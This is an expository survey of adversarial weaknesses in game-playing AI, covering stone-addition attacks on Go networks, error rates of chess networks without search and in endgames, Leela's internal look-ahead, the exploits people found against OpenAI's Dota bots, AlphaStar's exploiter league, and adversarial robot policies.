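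A member of the team that attacked KataGo thought that a final position printed in the earlier version did not look like the result of capturing a large ring, but he noted that this was hard to judge without the moves that led to it. He had asked for full game records, but the researchers had moved on to other projects. The responder therefore probably found a different fault from the one with circular groups, and the best available guess is a pass exploit.

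### Stones that should not matter

Lan and colleagues tested single positions instead of whole games. Researchers often test image classifiers by making changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice. Every change to a Go board is visible, so Lan and colleagues looked for changes that a player would notice but ignore.

They take a position from a real game and add either one stone, or one black and one white stone, leaving the same player to move. Each added stone must be "meaningless", that is, no more helpful to its owner than a pass. In Go, it must also lie in territory that already clearly belongs to one side, where another stone usually wastes a turn.

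A stronger player, the examiner, checks these conditions. It is KataGo with a 40-block network and 800 simulations per move, and it estimates the probability of winning on a scale from 0 to 1. An added stone may change that estimate by at most 0.1 compared with a pass, and the altered position as a whole must also stay within 0.1 of the original. The program under test then makes a policy error if, by the examiner's estimates:

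- its move in the original position costs at most 0.15;
- its move in the altered position costs at least 0.5;
- the original move would still be good in the altered position, to within 0.1;
- the new move would also have cost at least 0.5 in the original position.

The last two conditions make the errors easier for people to check, because both boards have the same right move and the same wrong move.

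The examiner can make mistakes too, especially when the program under test uses the same network. Lan and colleagues therefore give it a hint. They take the best move from the original position, a*, play it in the altered position s′, and have the examiner evaluate the result. The value of the altered position becomes

max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*))

The subtraction is needed because it is the opponent's turn after a*. The hint makes the examiner consider a good move even if the added stones have reduced the move's prior almost to zero.

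An average game offers about 600,000 altered positions, too many to search each with 800 simulations. Lan and colleagues use a shortcut to test value outputs. If the program's estimate v(s′) is at least 0.5 away from the examiner's V(s′), and V(s′) is within 0.1 of V(s), then v(s′) must be at least 0.4 away from V(s). The examiner has already computed V(s), so one run of the tested network can check this. The check rules out more than 99 per cent of altered positions, and a similar one works for policy errors. The whole method is usually over 100 times faster than brute force.

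### An example from an AlphaGo Zero game

In one position from AlphaGo Zero's self-play, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, on the bottom edge. KataGo finds this move with 50 simulations. After Lan and colleagues add two stones at B19 and P1, on the top and bottom edges, KataGo plays E11 instead. That move saves four black stones but gives up much more territory, and amateur players can see that it is a mistake.

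The added stones lower the prior of E1 so far that 50 simulations are too few to show how good it is. By the selection rule from earlier, with c = 1 and unvisited moves starting at 0, a move with a prior of 0.05 scores 0.05 × √49 = 0.35 after 49 visits to other moves. If the search's top move has a value of +0.4, the search still hasn't tried the move with the low prior.

### How often the programs went wrong

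Lan and colleagues tested the raw networks of the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI on 99 games by professionals and strong programs. By adding at most two stones to positions from these games, they found a policy error in 92 per cent of games for KataGo and in 96 or 97 per cent for the others. For KataGo, 48 per cent of games contained an altered position where its move lowered the position's value by at least 0.9, which turns an almost certain win into an almost certain loss.

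These percentages count games in which the method found at least one position that the network got wrong. Such positions are rare. For KataGo's policy, the method ran the network about 128,000 times per game and found roughly one error per 140,000 evaluations. Errors in the value output were easier to find, with one in every game after an average of about 6,000 evaluations.

They then let KataGo search, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games:

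| KataGo's simulations per move | Games with a policy error, one added stone | Games with a policy error, at most two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A very small search seems to have made KataGo slightly less robust, though with 19 games the difference between 84 and 100 per cent is only three games. A plausible reason is that a search of five simulations relies heavily on the value output, which the added stones mislead more easily than the policy. At 50 simulations the search clearly helps. (The paper's abstract gives 58 per cent for losing moves at this level, but in the detailed results that is the figure for value errors.)

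Three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them, and accepted the rest after longer discussion. They could confirm all the bad moves by raw networks, but only 70 per cent of those by programs that searched. Programs that search tend to avoid obvious blunders, so their remaining errors are subtler, and classifying them as errors relies more on the examiner being right.

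One-sided games were harder to attack. In 20 games between the 40-block KataGo and a much weaker version limited to five simulations, adding one stone never produced a policy error. Lan and colleagues suggest that a network can easily judge a game that one side is clearly winning, and that few moves are bad enough to lose it.

The same method found errors in NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. The tested network had won all 1,000 games against a traditional search program. In 10 of 20 self-play games, adding stones still led the network to make mistakes that this weaker program could identify.

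### The objection to added stones

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. The input therefore implies that KataGo has just wasted a turn, which it would hardly ever do. They also point out that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign or play the worst move on the board.

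This criticism is right when the method is judged as an attack. Nobody can place the extra stones in a real game, so the results are weak evidence of how often an opponent could beat KataGo, and they give no lower bound on its exploitability. Lan and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that they could not steer a program into the positions they found.

Lan and colleagues' results also support the point about move history. In the E1 example, if KataGo's input shows White's earlier move at E3 as the most recent one, even the raw network plays E1 correctly. They then averaged the policy over two versions of the history that ended in different moves. On the 19 self-play games, this cut the share of games with a policy error from 84 to 58 per cent for one added stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent for at most two. Part of the fragility therefore comes from the network giving too much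 weight to the last move. A large part remained after averaging, although averaging does not fully remove the influence of the history.

The test still shows that a strong preference for the right move can depend on details unrelated to why the move is right. E1 killed the white stones both before and after the change, so that alone can't explain why KataGo preferred it in the original position. A high probability on a good move is therefore weak evidence that the network would find the same move in a slightly different position. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) considers why such simple changes hurt AlphaZero so badly and whether a better algorithm could make its networks more robust.

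Lan and colleagues dismissed the pass attack on KataGo because its adversary would lose under the way people normally score a game. They described steering a program into a real blunder as an open problem. The adversary that captures rings later did this in complete games, using only legal moves.

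## Unsearched networks in chess and in solved endgames

KataGo's policy is meant to guide a search, but researchers have also built chess networks to play without one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to imitate Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, which relies heavily on search (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). Their largest network earned a grandmaster-level rating against people, but its rating against other programs was almost 600 points lower. Computers can work out perfect play in some chess and Go endgames, so researchers can count every mistake a network makes in them.

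### Three training targets

Ruoss and colleagues took ten million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning in every position and after every legal move. This gave them about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion moves. They compared three things a network could learn from this data:

- Stockfish's best move. The loss is −log P(a*), where a* is that move, and the program plays the move with the highest probability. This is called behavioural cloning.
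- The value of a position. The program runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- The value of each move. The network receives a position and a move, and predicts the chance of winning after it. The program tries every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

Behavioural cloning gives the least protection against blunders. Its loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the best move. If that is 60 per cent, the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, whether the other 40 per cent goes to a move that is almost as good or to one that loses the queen. AlphaZero's cross-entropy loss has a similar weakness, but the visit shares it uses as targets contain some information about the other moves.

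With move values, every blunder in the data has its own label, and training heavily penalises a network that rates a losing move at 90 per cent. However, the program plays the highest-rated move, so a single overestimate can cause a mistake. Suppose a position has one good move and 29 bad ones, and the network has a 0.1 per cent chance of overrating each bad move enough to prefer it. If these errors are independent, the program plays a bad move in about 3 per cent of such positions. The training loss is also still an average over positions from human games.

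Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on 40 million examples each, one to predict position values, one to predict move values and one by behavioural cloning, then played them against each other. The position-value and move-value networks finished 264 and 252 Elo points above the behavioural cloning network. When all three learned from the same one million games, the move-value network did best, at 492 points above behavioural cloning, because each position supplies about 30 moves to learn from. They suspect that behavioural cloning would largely catch up if it learned Stockfish's preferences over all the moves, but they did not test this.

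The mix of training positions mattered even more in one test. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions so that common openings did not dominate the data. A network trained on this data solved 83.3 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, in which one line of play is clearly best, while a network trained on positions as often as they occur in real games solved only 49.9 per cent.

### Ratings against people and against bots

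The largest network, which has 270 million parameters and learned move values, reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, but only 2,299 when nearly all its opponents were bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. People and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

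Chess masters who reviewed the games found some support for the last explanation. Most of the losses to bots resulted from one tactical blunder that the opponent refuted. In one game, the network took a pawn with its bishop, and a pawn move in reply won the bishop. But the review was informal, and no experiment distinguished between the three explanations.

The network also plays worse in unfamiliar positions. A version with nine million parameters was rated 2,054 on Lichess, but only 1,539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces in the starting position.

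None of the opponents trained specifically to beat the network. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that people might find weaknesses by playing it repeatedly, because it always chooses the same move in the same position. To make this harder, they added a little randomness to its first five moves.

### Repetitions and unfinished wins

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network receives only the current position as input, so it cannot detect when a repetition is coming. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets a move's value to 50 per cent if it would complete the third repetition. The check covers that final move, but the network still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

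The network can also fail to finish a game it is winning. The training data counts every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, however many moves it takes. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five, and it may switch between winning plans from turn to turn. It can then draw the game or make a losing mistake before it reaches checkmate.

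To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish rate all five above 99 per cent. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect some help from an engine that searches, in just the positions where the network has trouble.

### Leela Chess Zero without search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Ruoss and colleagues included both programs in a tournament with their own networks:

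| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

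In the value-only rows, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result. This looks only one move ahead, but it made both programs stronger than their raw policies.

The table also shows that a network can be good at solving puzzles but less reliable in games. The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower. In a game, the network has to avoid blunders in every position, including the many where there is no tactic to find.

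How the program picks a move from the policy greatly affects how well it plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) rated a Leela policy at 2,268 when it always played the most probable move, and at 1,367 when it sampled from the probabilities. The gap fits the earlier calculation of how small chances of a blunder add up.

Leela's developers have since improved the raw network. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the project's convolutional networks had trouble with ideas that involve squares far apart. smatovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes the team's estimate that the raw policy of BT4, a transformer, was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than that of their best convolutional network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4 without search won all five games against a human rated above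 2,100, though five games are too few to measure its strength precisely.

*Chessformer* (2026) presents a newer Leela transformer with 191 million parameters. Wizwand's benchmark page *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)* (2026) lists its ratings without search as 2,374 using the policy output and 2,466 using the value output, compared with 2,299 for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues.

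Search still adds far more playing strength than these improvements do. Braun's chess network was rated 1,658 when playing from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, so most of the gain came from smaller searches.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that training a policy to copy search prepares it poorly for playing without search. It proposes training the policy on the results of games it plays without search, so that the training goal and positions match how the policy will be used. However, self-play can still leave weaknesses that both sides share.

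### Mistakes in chess endgames

Tablebases store the computed result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to test Leela on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so moves that only delayed a win did not count.

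With three pieces, a strong Leela network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search, and none with 400 simulations per move. The four-piece endgames were harder:

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 (0.15%) | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 |
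| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 (0.01%) | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 (0.14%) | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 (0.24%) | 196 |

Overall, the fully trained network made a mistake in about one position in 430 when it used its raw policy, and in about one in 29,000 with 400 simulations. An early network with very little training made mistakes in 10 per cent of the positions without search and 0.8 per cent with it. In these endgames, the fully trained policy without search was therefore more accurate than the early network with 400 simulations.

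The raw policy did worst in uncommon positions. In queen-versus-rook endgames, only 3.4 per cent of positions are draws, and the policy made mistakes in about 2 per cent of those. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate or, for drawn positions, the number of moves to a loss after a mistake. Groups with fewer positions tended to have higher error rates. This fits the idea that training covers rare positions poorly, but the researchers did not measure how often each kind of position came up in Leela's training games.

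Search corrected every mistake where the result was only a few moves away, but errors remained in positions that took longer to resolve. Haque extended the tests to five-piece endgames in a master's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection*. Husna and Müller (2025) write in *Analysing KataGo* that some of those endgames are far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

### KataGo against an exact solver

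Husna and Müller ran a similar test in Go. Near the end of a Go game, the remaining fights often happen in separate parts of the board. An exact solver can analyse each part and combine the results to find the best move. The test problems come from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, and White can win each one by half a point with perfect play.

They used the 22 original problems and 22 modified versions that separate the local fights more clearly. They also used positions from games in which both sides played perfectly, and simplified versions of one problem. The results are averages over five runs with a strong KataGo network:

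| Test set | Positions | Errors without search | Errors with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The original and modified problems usually have only one or two correct moves, while many positions in the larger sets have between four and ten, so the very low error rates in the larger sets are partly due to easier problems. The high error rates do not mean that KataGo is bad at ordinary endgames, since a half-point mistake changes the result only when a game is extremely close.

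KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of empty points, where several moves have similar values. It often captured stones when another move was worth slightly more. Starting from the perfect-game positions, KataGo with 500 visits per move kept its winning position in 90.8 per cent of games against the solver. The solver punishes any mistake but does not seek out positions that KataGo handles badly.

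### When search makes the move worse

A search can replace a correct move with a wrong one if the value output misjudges the positions it reaches. Haque and colleagues give two examples from chess:

| | Prior of winning move | Prior of drawing move | Value after winning move | Value after drawing move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.0728 | 0.0702 | 0.2707 | 0.2834 |
| Second position | 0.3563 | 0.3480 | 0.1053 | 0.1457 |

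In both positions, the raw policy gave the winning move a slightly higher probability, but the value output rated the drawing move slightly higher. Since the two probabilities were almost equal, a small search followed the values and chose the draw. A deeper search reached positions that the network evaluated more accurately. In the second position, the search chose the wrong move with up to 1,600 simulations but consistently chose the winning move from 2,700.

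In each case, the policy preferred the correct move by less than one percentage point, so the search overturned only a narrow preference. Haque and colleagues do not say how often this happened. It must have been fairly rare compared with the search correcting the policy's mistakes, because 400 simulations cut total mistakes in four-piece endgames by a factor of about 67.

In Go, more search did not always correct the error. Husna and Müller doubled KataGo's search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. With the strong network, the share of correct moves rose at first and then started to fall. In one of the modified problems, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched deeper. The value output was about as high for the losing moves as for the winning ones, so extra visits did little to distinguish them.

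In one of the original problems, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, almost all further search went to a losing move that had started with a low prior. In the chess examples, a deeper search eventually found a clear win, but in these Go problems the half-point difference may not become clear until many more local fights have finished. That would explain why the search detected it late or not at all.

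### Error rates and deliberate opponents

The endgame tests measure how often a program goes wrong on a fixed set of positions, not what an opponent could achieve by looking for its errors, as the trained opponents did in Go. In chess endgames with one pawn on each side, Leela's raw policy chooses correctly in more than 99.5 per cent of positions. It chooses wrongly in the other 20,884, and an opponent who looks for errors needs to reach only one of them.

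Neither Haque and colleagues nor Husna and Müller tested whether an opponent could reach such positions from the start of a game. The tablebases also weight every legal position equally, including many that hardly ever arise in sensible play. The error rates therefore give no useful lower bound on exploitability in complete games.

### Can a network look ahead internally?

A network might avoid some tactical mistakes without an external search if its layers computed the consequences of a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found evidence that Leela's policy network looks ahead in this way in some positions (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024).

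The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and kept those that the stronger network solved, which left about 22,500. In one example, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook. To recognize that the knight move works, the network has to account for the square where the rook will land two turns later, counting both players' turns.

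Leela's transformer keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues changed a position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied one square's activations into the run on the original position. If this made the correct move much less likely, the network must have been using information stored in that square's activations.

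The landing square of the player's next move was unusually important. Replacing its activations at one layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the next most important square had an average effect of only 0.55.

Two further tests supported this result. Jenner and colleagues found a connection that carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first. Removing this connection, which is a single number, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. They also trained a simple model, or probe, to predict the player's next move from the network's activations. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, whereas with a network with random parameters it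 predicted the landing square correctly 15 per cent of the time.

These experiments show that information about later moves affects the network's choice, but not that the network compares several possible lines, as a search does. Jenner and colleagues looked only at difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, so their results do not show how often or how reliably it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Many of the puzzles involved sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in the others.

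In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same kind of network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Sandmann and colleagues then found that the network can compute the right move and still output another. They read off the move probabilities that each layer would give if the later layers changed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. The tests from Jenner and colleagues showed that information about the later moves was still present and affected the output.

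Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and some were mates in two. The network usually played a quiet move instead of the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers favour safe play too strongly. When they changed the activations so that the opponent's threats influenced its moves less, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

On these puzzles, Leela's self-play search gave an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so the training target would have pushed the policy towards that move if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and the network applied a preference for safety that works well in more common positions.

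In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the policy chose. A search can therefore correct this error much more easily than KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups, where the policy and value outputs are both wrong. Leela found the correct moves when given enough search.

Making the network less cautious let it solve 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000, but it then failed 129 that it had solved before. Puzzles contain far more successful sacrifices than ordinary games do, so the change could well make the network play worse overall.

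## Video-game and robot-simulation agents that had no search

Leela can correct many of its policy's mistakes by searching, but the best-known video-game programs had no search. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, chose their actions directly from a policy network. Hand-written scripts handled a few of OpenAI Five's decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. Their developers trained both programs by policy gradient, which learns from the results of games rather than from a search's output. People found a few tactics that repeatedly beat OpenAI's programs, and in one simulated robot contest, an opponent that never stood up won most of its games.

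### What policy gradient rewards

Policy-gradient training adjusts a network's parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = Σ over x of d(x)·u(σ_θ, x)

where σ_θ is the network's strategy, d(x) is the share of training games against opponent x, and u(σ_θ, x) is the average return, or total reward, in those games. An opponent that never appears in training has d(x) = 0, so the network could lose every game to it without lowering J. If an opponent that always wins appears in one game in 10,000, learning to beat it raises the average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

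To increase J, the program plays games and makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the value output predicted, and less likely if it led to a worse one. On average, this changes the action's score in the network's output in proportion to

p(a)·(Q(a) − V)

where p(a) is the action's probability, Q(a) is the average return after taking it, and V is the average return over all actions. Because of the second factor, an action that loses the game gets a larger correction than an equally likely action that is slightly inferior. The cross-entropy loss used for KataGo's policy doesn't make this distinction directly. But because of the first factor, an action that the policy almost never tries gets almost no correction, even if it would win the game.

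### The 2017 one-against-one bot

In Dota 2, each player controls a hero, and each side tries to destroy the main building in the other's base. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards the enemy throughout the game. The full game has five players on each side, but OpenAI began with a bot for the one-on-one version. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) states that the bot learned from scratch by self-play, without imitation learning or tree search.

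OpenAI's Dota 2 bot beat several leading professionals in August 2017, including Arteezy by ten games to none. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) also describes a loss to the professional Pajkatt, who won one of his three games. He bought a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early, then drew the bot into a fight and healed himself during it. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. It had trained with only a few dozen approved sets of items, and OpenAI responded to the loss by adding Pajkatt's.

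At a public event that week, players tried to beat the bot by any means possible. In more than 1,000 games, they found three methods that worked:

- A player could get the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared. By repeating this, the player led dozens of creeps around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell.
- Two items, orb of venom and wind lace, made a player much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot once more.
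- Skilled players could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five attack spells in quick succession.

The creep trick resembles the attacks on KataGo most closely, because the player doesn't have to outfight the bot. The spell attack looks more like stronger play, since OpenAI wrote that it required a lot of skill. The item trick is between the two, because it relied on an unusual purchase, like Pajkatt's wand, but the player still had to win two fights.

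Self-play also produced a habit that made sense only against other copies of the bot. Shortly before the match with Arteezy, a new version began losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps because it had learned to bait its copies into attacking too aggressively. OpenAI used an older version for the first wave until further self-play fixed the problem by teaching the copies to counter the bait.

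OpenAI thought it could fix the three public exploits by adding the missing tactics to training, as it had done after the loss to Pajkatt. OpenAI wrote that the five-against-five game would require a system that could handle strange situations it had never encountered.

### How OpenAI Five trained

OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, each controlling a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with about 159 million parameters that sampled an action from its probabilities 7.5 times a second. The reward combined winning with smaller goals such as collecting resources, and the program subtracted the other team's reward from it.

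In 80 per cent of training games, the latest network played itself. In the rest, it played earlier versions, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer used. The program gave each earlier version i a score q_i and chose it with probability p_i, proportional to e^(q_i). Whenever the latest network beat that version, the program updated the score to

q_i − 0.01/(N·p_i)

where N is the number of earlier versions. Versions that kept losing therefore appeared less often, while versions that still won kept their scores.

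The developers also varied the heroes, the items and the heroes' starting strength, because human opponents would create a wide range of situations. One change addressed the problem of actions that a policy stops trying. Killing Roshan, a powerful monster, earns a team rewards. Early networks were too weak to kill it, so they learned to stay away and might never have tried again once they were strong enough. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health randomly between zero and its full value, so that weak networks sometimes succeeded.

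Another change randomly assigned heroes to different parts of the map, after the networks had started to move all five around as a group. Berner and colleagues later tested training without this change and found that it had made little difference. Such randomisation makes the conditions of play more varied, but the tactics of OpenAI Five's opponents still came from its own training history.

### Wins and losses against people

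OpenAI Five lost several matches in 2018 and then won all its major matches in 2019:

| Date | Opponent | Games won by OpenAI Five | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0 | 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
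| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2 | 0 |

The loss on 5 August provides little evidence about exploitation during play because the audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for the program (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month, the program seems to have lost to professional teams mostly because they played better. OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* concluded that the program needed more training and bug fixes, and later versions did beat professional teams. But Berner and colleagues describe an early strategic weakness. OpenAI Five relied on large group fights and could fall behind, with no way to recover, if the other team avoided them.

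Against OG, the program played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without certain items. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OG tried to exploit the program's weaknesses but lost both games. OpenAI knew that the 2017 bot was exploitable, and it opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019 partly to find out whether the new program was exploitable too.

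In this event, the Arena, OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 different teams. The published win rate of 99.4 per cent counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before the main game began. Excluding all abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent.

One team won ten games in a row, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), three others won three in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team with ten wins consistently used split-pushing, attacking in several parts of the map at once instead of gathering for a fight. Ten consecutive wins against a program that lost about one completed game in 100 can hardly be luck. The team may also have been very strong, but general skill probably doesn't fully explain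 the streak, since the world champions had just lost to the program twice.

Split-pushing may have worked because the final version of OpenAI Five still relied heavily on large group battles, though no experiment tested this. The bot may also have been weak against "pulling", which means luring creeps off their normal path. Galdorf's *OpenAI bot crushes Dota 2 champions* quotes a claim that OpenAI Five never learned pulling in self-play and so did not know how to respond to it. The claim fits the training objective, but it doesn't show that pulling decided any of the lost games.

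People also had much less time than a trained adversary to look for weaknesses. GamesBeat reported that the Arena games totaled 10.7 years of play, about as much as the program's self-play produced every 12 minutes.

OpenAI's own later experiment is a clearer case of losing to a stronger player. Berner and colleagues trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of their training system. Rerun used about 20 per cent of the original computing power and won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five, which puts OpenAI Five's exploitability at 0.48 or more on the scale from 0 to 0.5. But the result isn't evidence of a specific fault in OpenAI Five, because Rerun learned by ordinary self-play and had not trained to beat it.

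### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

DeepMind made finding weaknesses part of AlphaStar's training. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, with much of the map hidden. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained the network to imitate human games. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for moving too far from human play.

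The human games supplied strategies that policy gradient would probably not have found. For example, a network that fights well with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, so training discourages aircraft before the network has learned to use them well. In a simplified test, AlphaStar reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with human data but only 149 without it, below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

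Reinforcement learning took place in a league with three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. Two kinds of exploiter looked for their weaknesses:

- Three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70 per cent of games, or reached a time limit, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then restarted from the network that imitated people.
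- Six league exploiters trained against frozen players from the whole league, looking for strategies that none of them could beat.

By the end, the league had produced almost 900 players. A main agent played 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players of all kinds. The remaining 15 per cent were mainly against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that it could no longer beat.

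For most games against past players, the league chose opponent x with a probability proportional to

(1 − w(x))^k

where w(x) is the main agent's win rate against x, and k sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose the league has 99 players that the agent beats 95 per cent of the time and one exploiter that it beats only 10 per cent of the time. Choosing uniformly would give the exploiter 1 per cent of the games. The formula gives it 15 per cent if k = 1 and 77 per cent if k = 2.

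Vinyals and colleagues say this approximates maximising the worst-case result instead of the average. It protects only against opponents already in the league, so its effectiveness depends on how well the exploiters find new ones. Main agents and exploiters train at the same time, which is close to what Tseng and colleagues later suggested for Go.

### What the league's tests show

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution on one map, with both sides playing the same race:

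| Players in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column serves as a measure of exploitability, and a higher figure means a less exploitable league. The exploiters therefore made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. However, the measure compares whole leagues, while a person plays against a single agent. It also doesn't test the finished agent against a new adversary trained to beat it, which is how later researchers found KataGo's weaknesses.

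Another comparison shows that ratings can hide a weakness. Main agents trained only by self-play had an Elo rating of 1,519, just 21 points lower than agents that also played past opponents. But against the past version they found hardest to beat, the self-play agents won 46 per cent of games on average over training, compared with 71 per cent for the others.

The final AlphaStar played 90 games on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It won 25 of 30 as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. The service's normal matchmaking chose its opponents, so many of the 29 losses may simply have been to good players.

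These games were a poor test of exploitability because AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study its habits and come back with a plan, as teams in the Arena could. In an earlier round of testing, people worked out which account was AlphaStar's, and DeepMind stopped the test. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly measure exploitation under repeated play.

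### Robots that win by falling over

Before the attacks on KataGo, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described adversaries trained against fixed victim policies in simulated robot contests. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary by policy gradient for 20 million timesteps, rewarding it only for winning. Each run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

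In the task You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent by staying on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground.

In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

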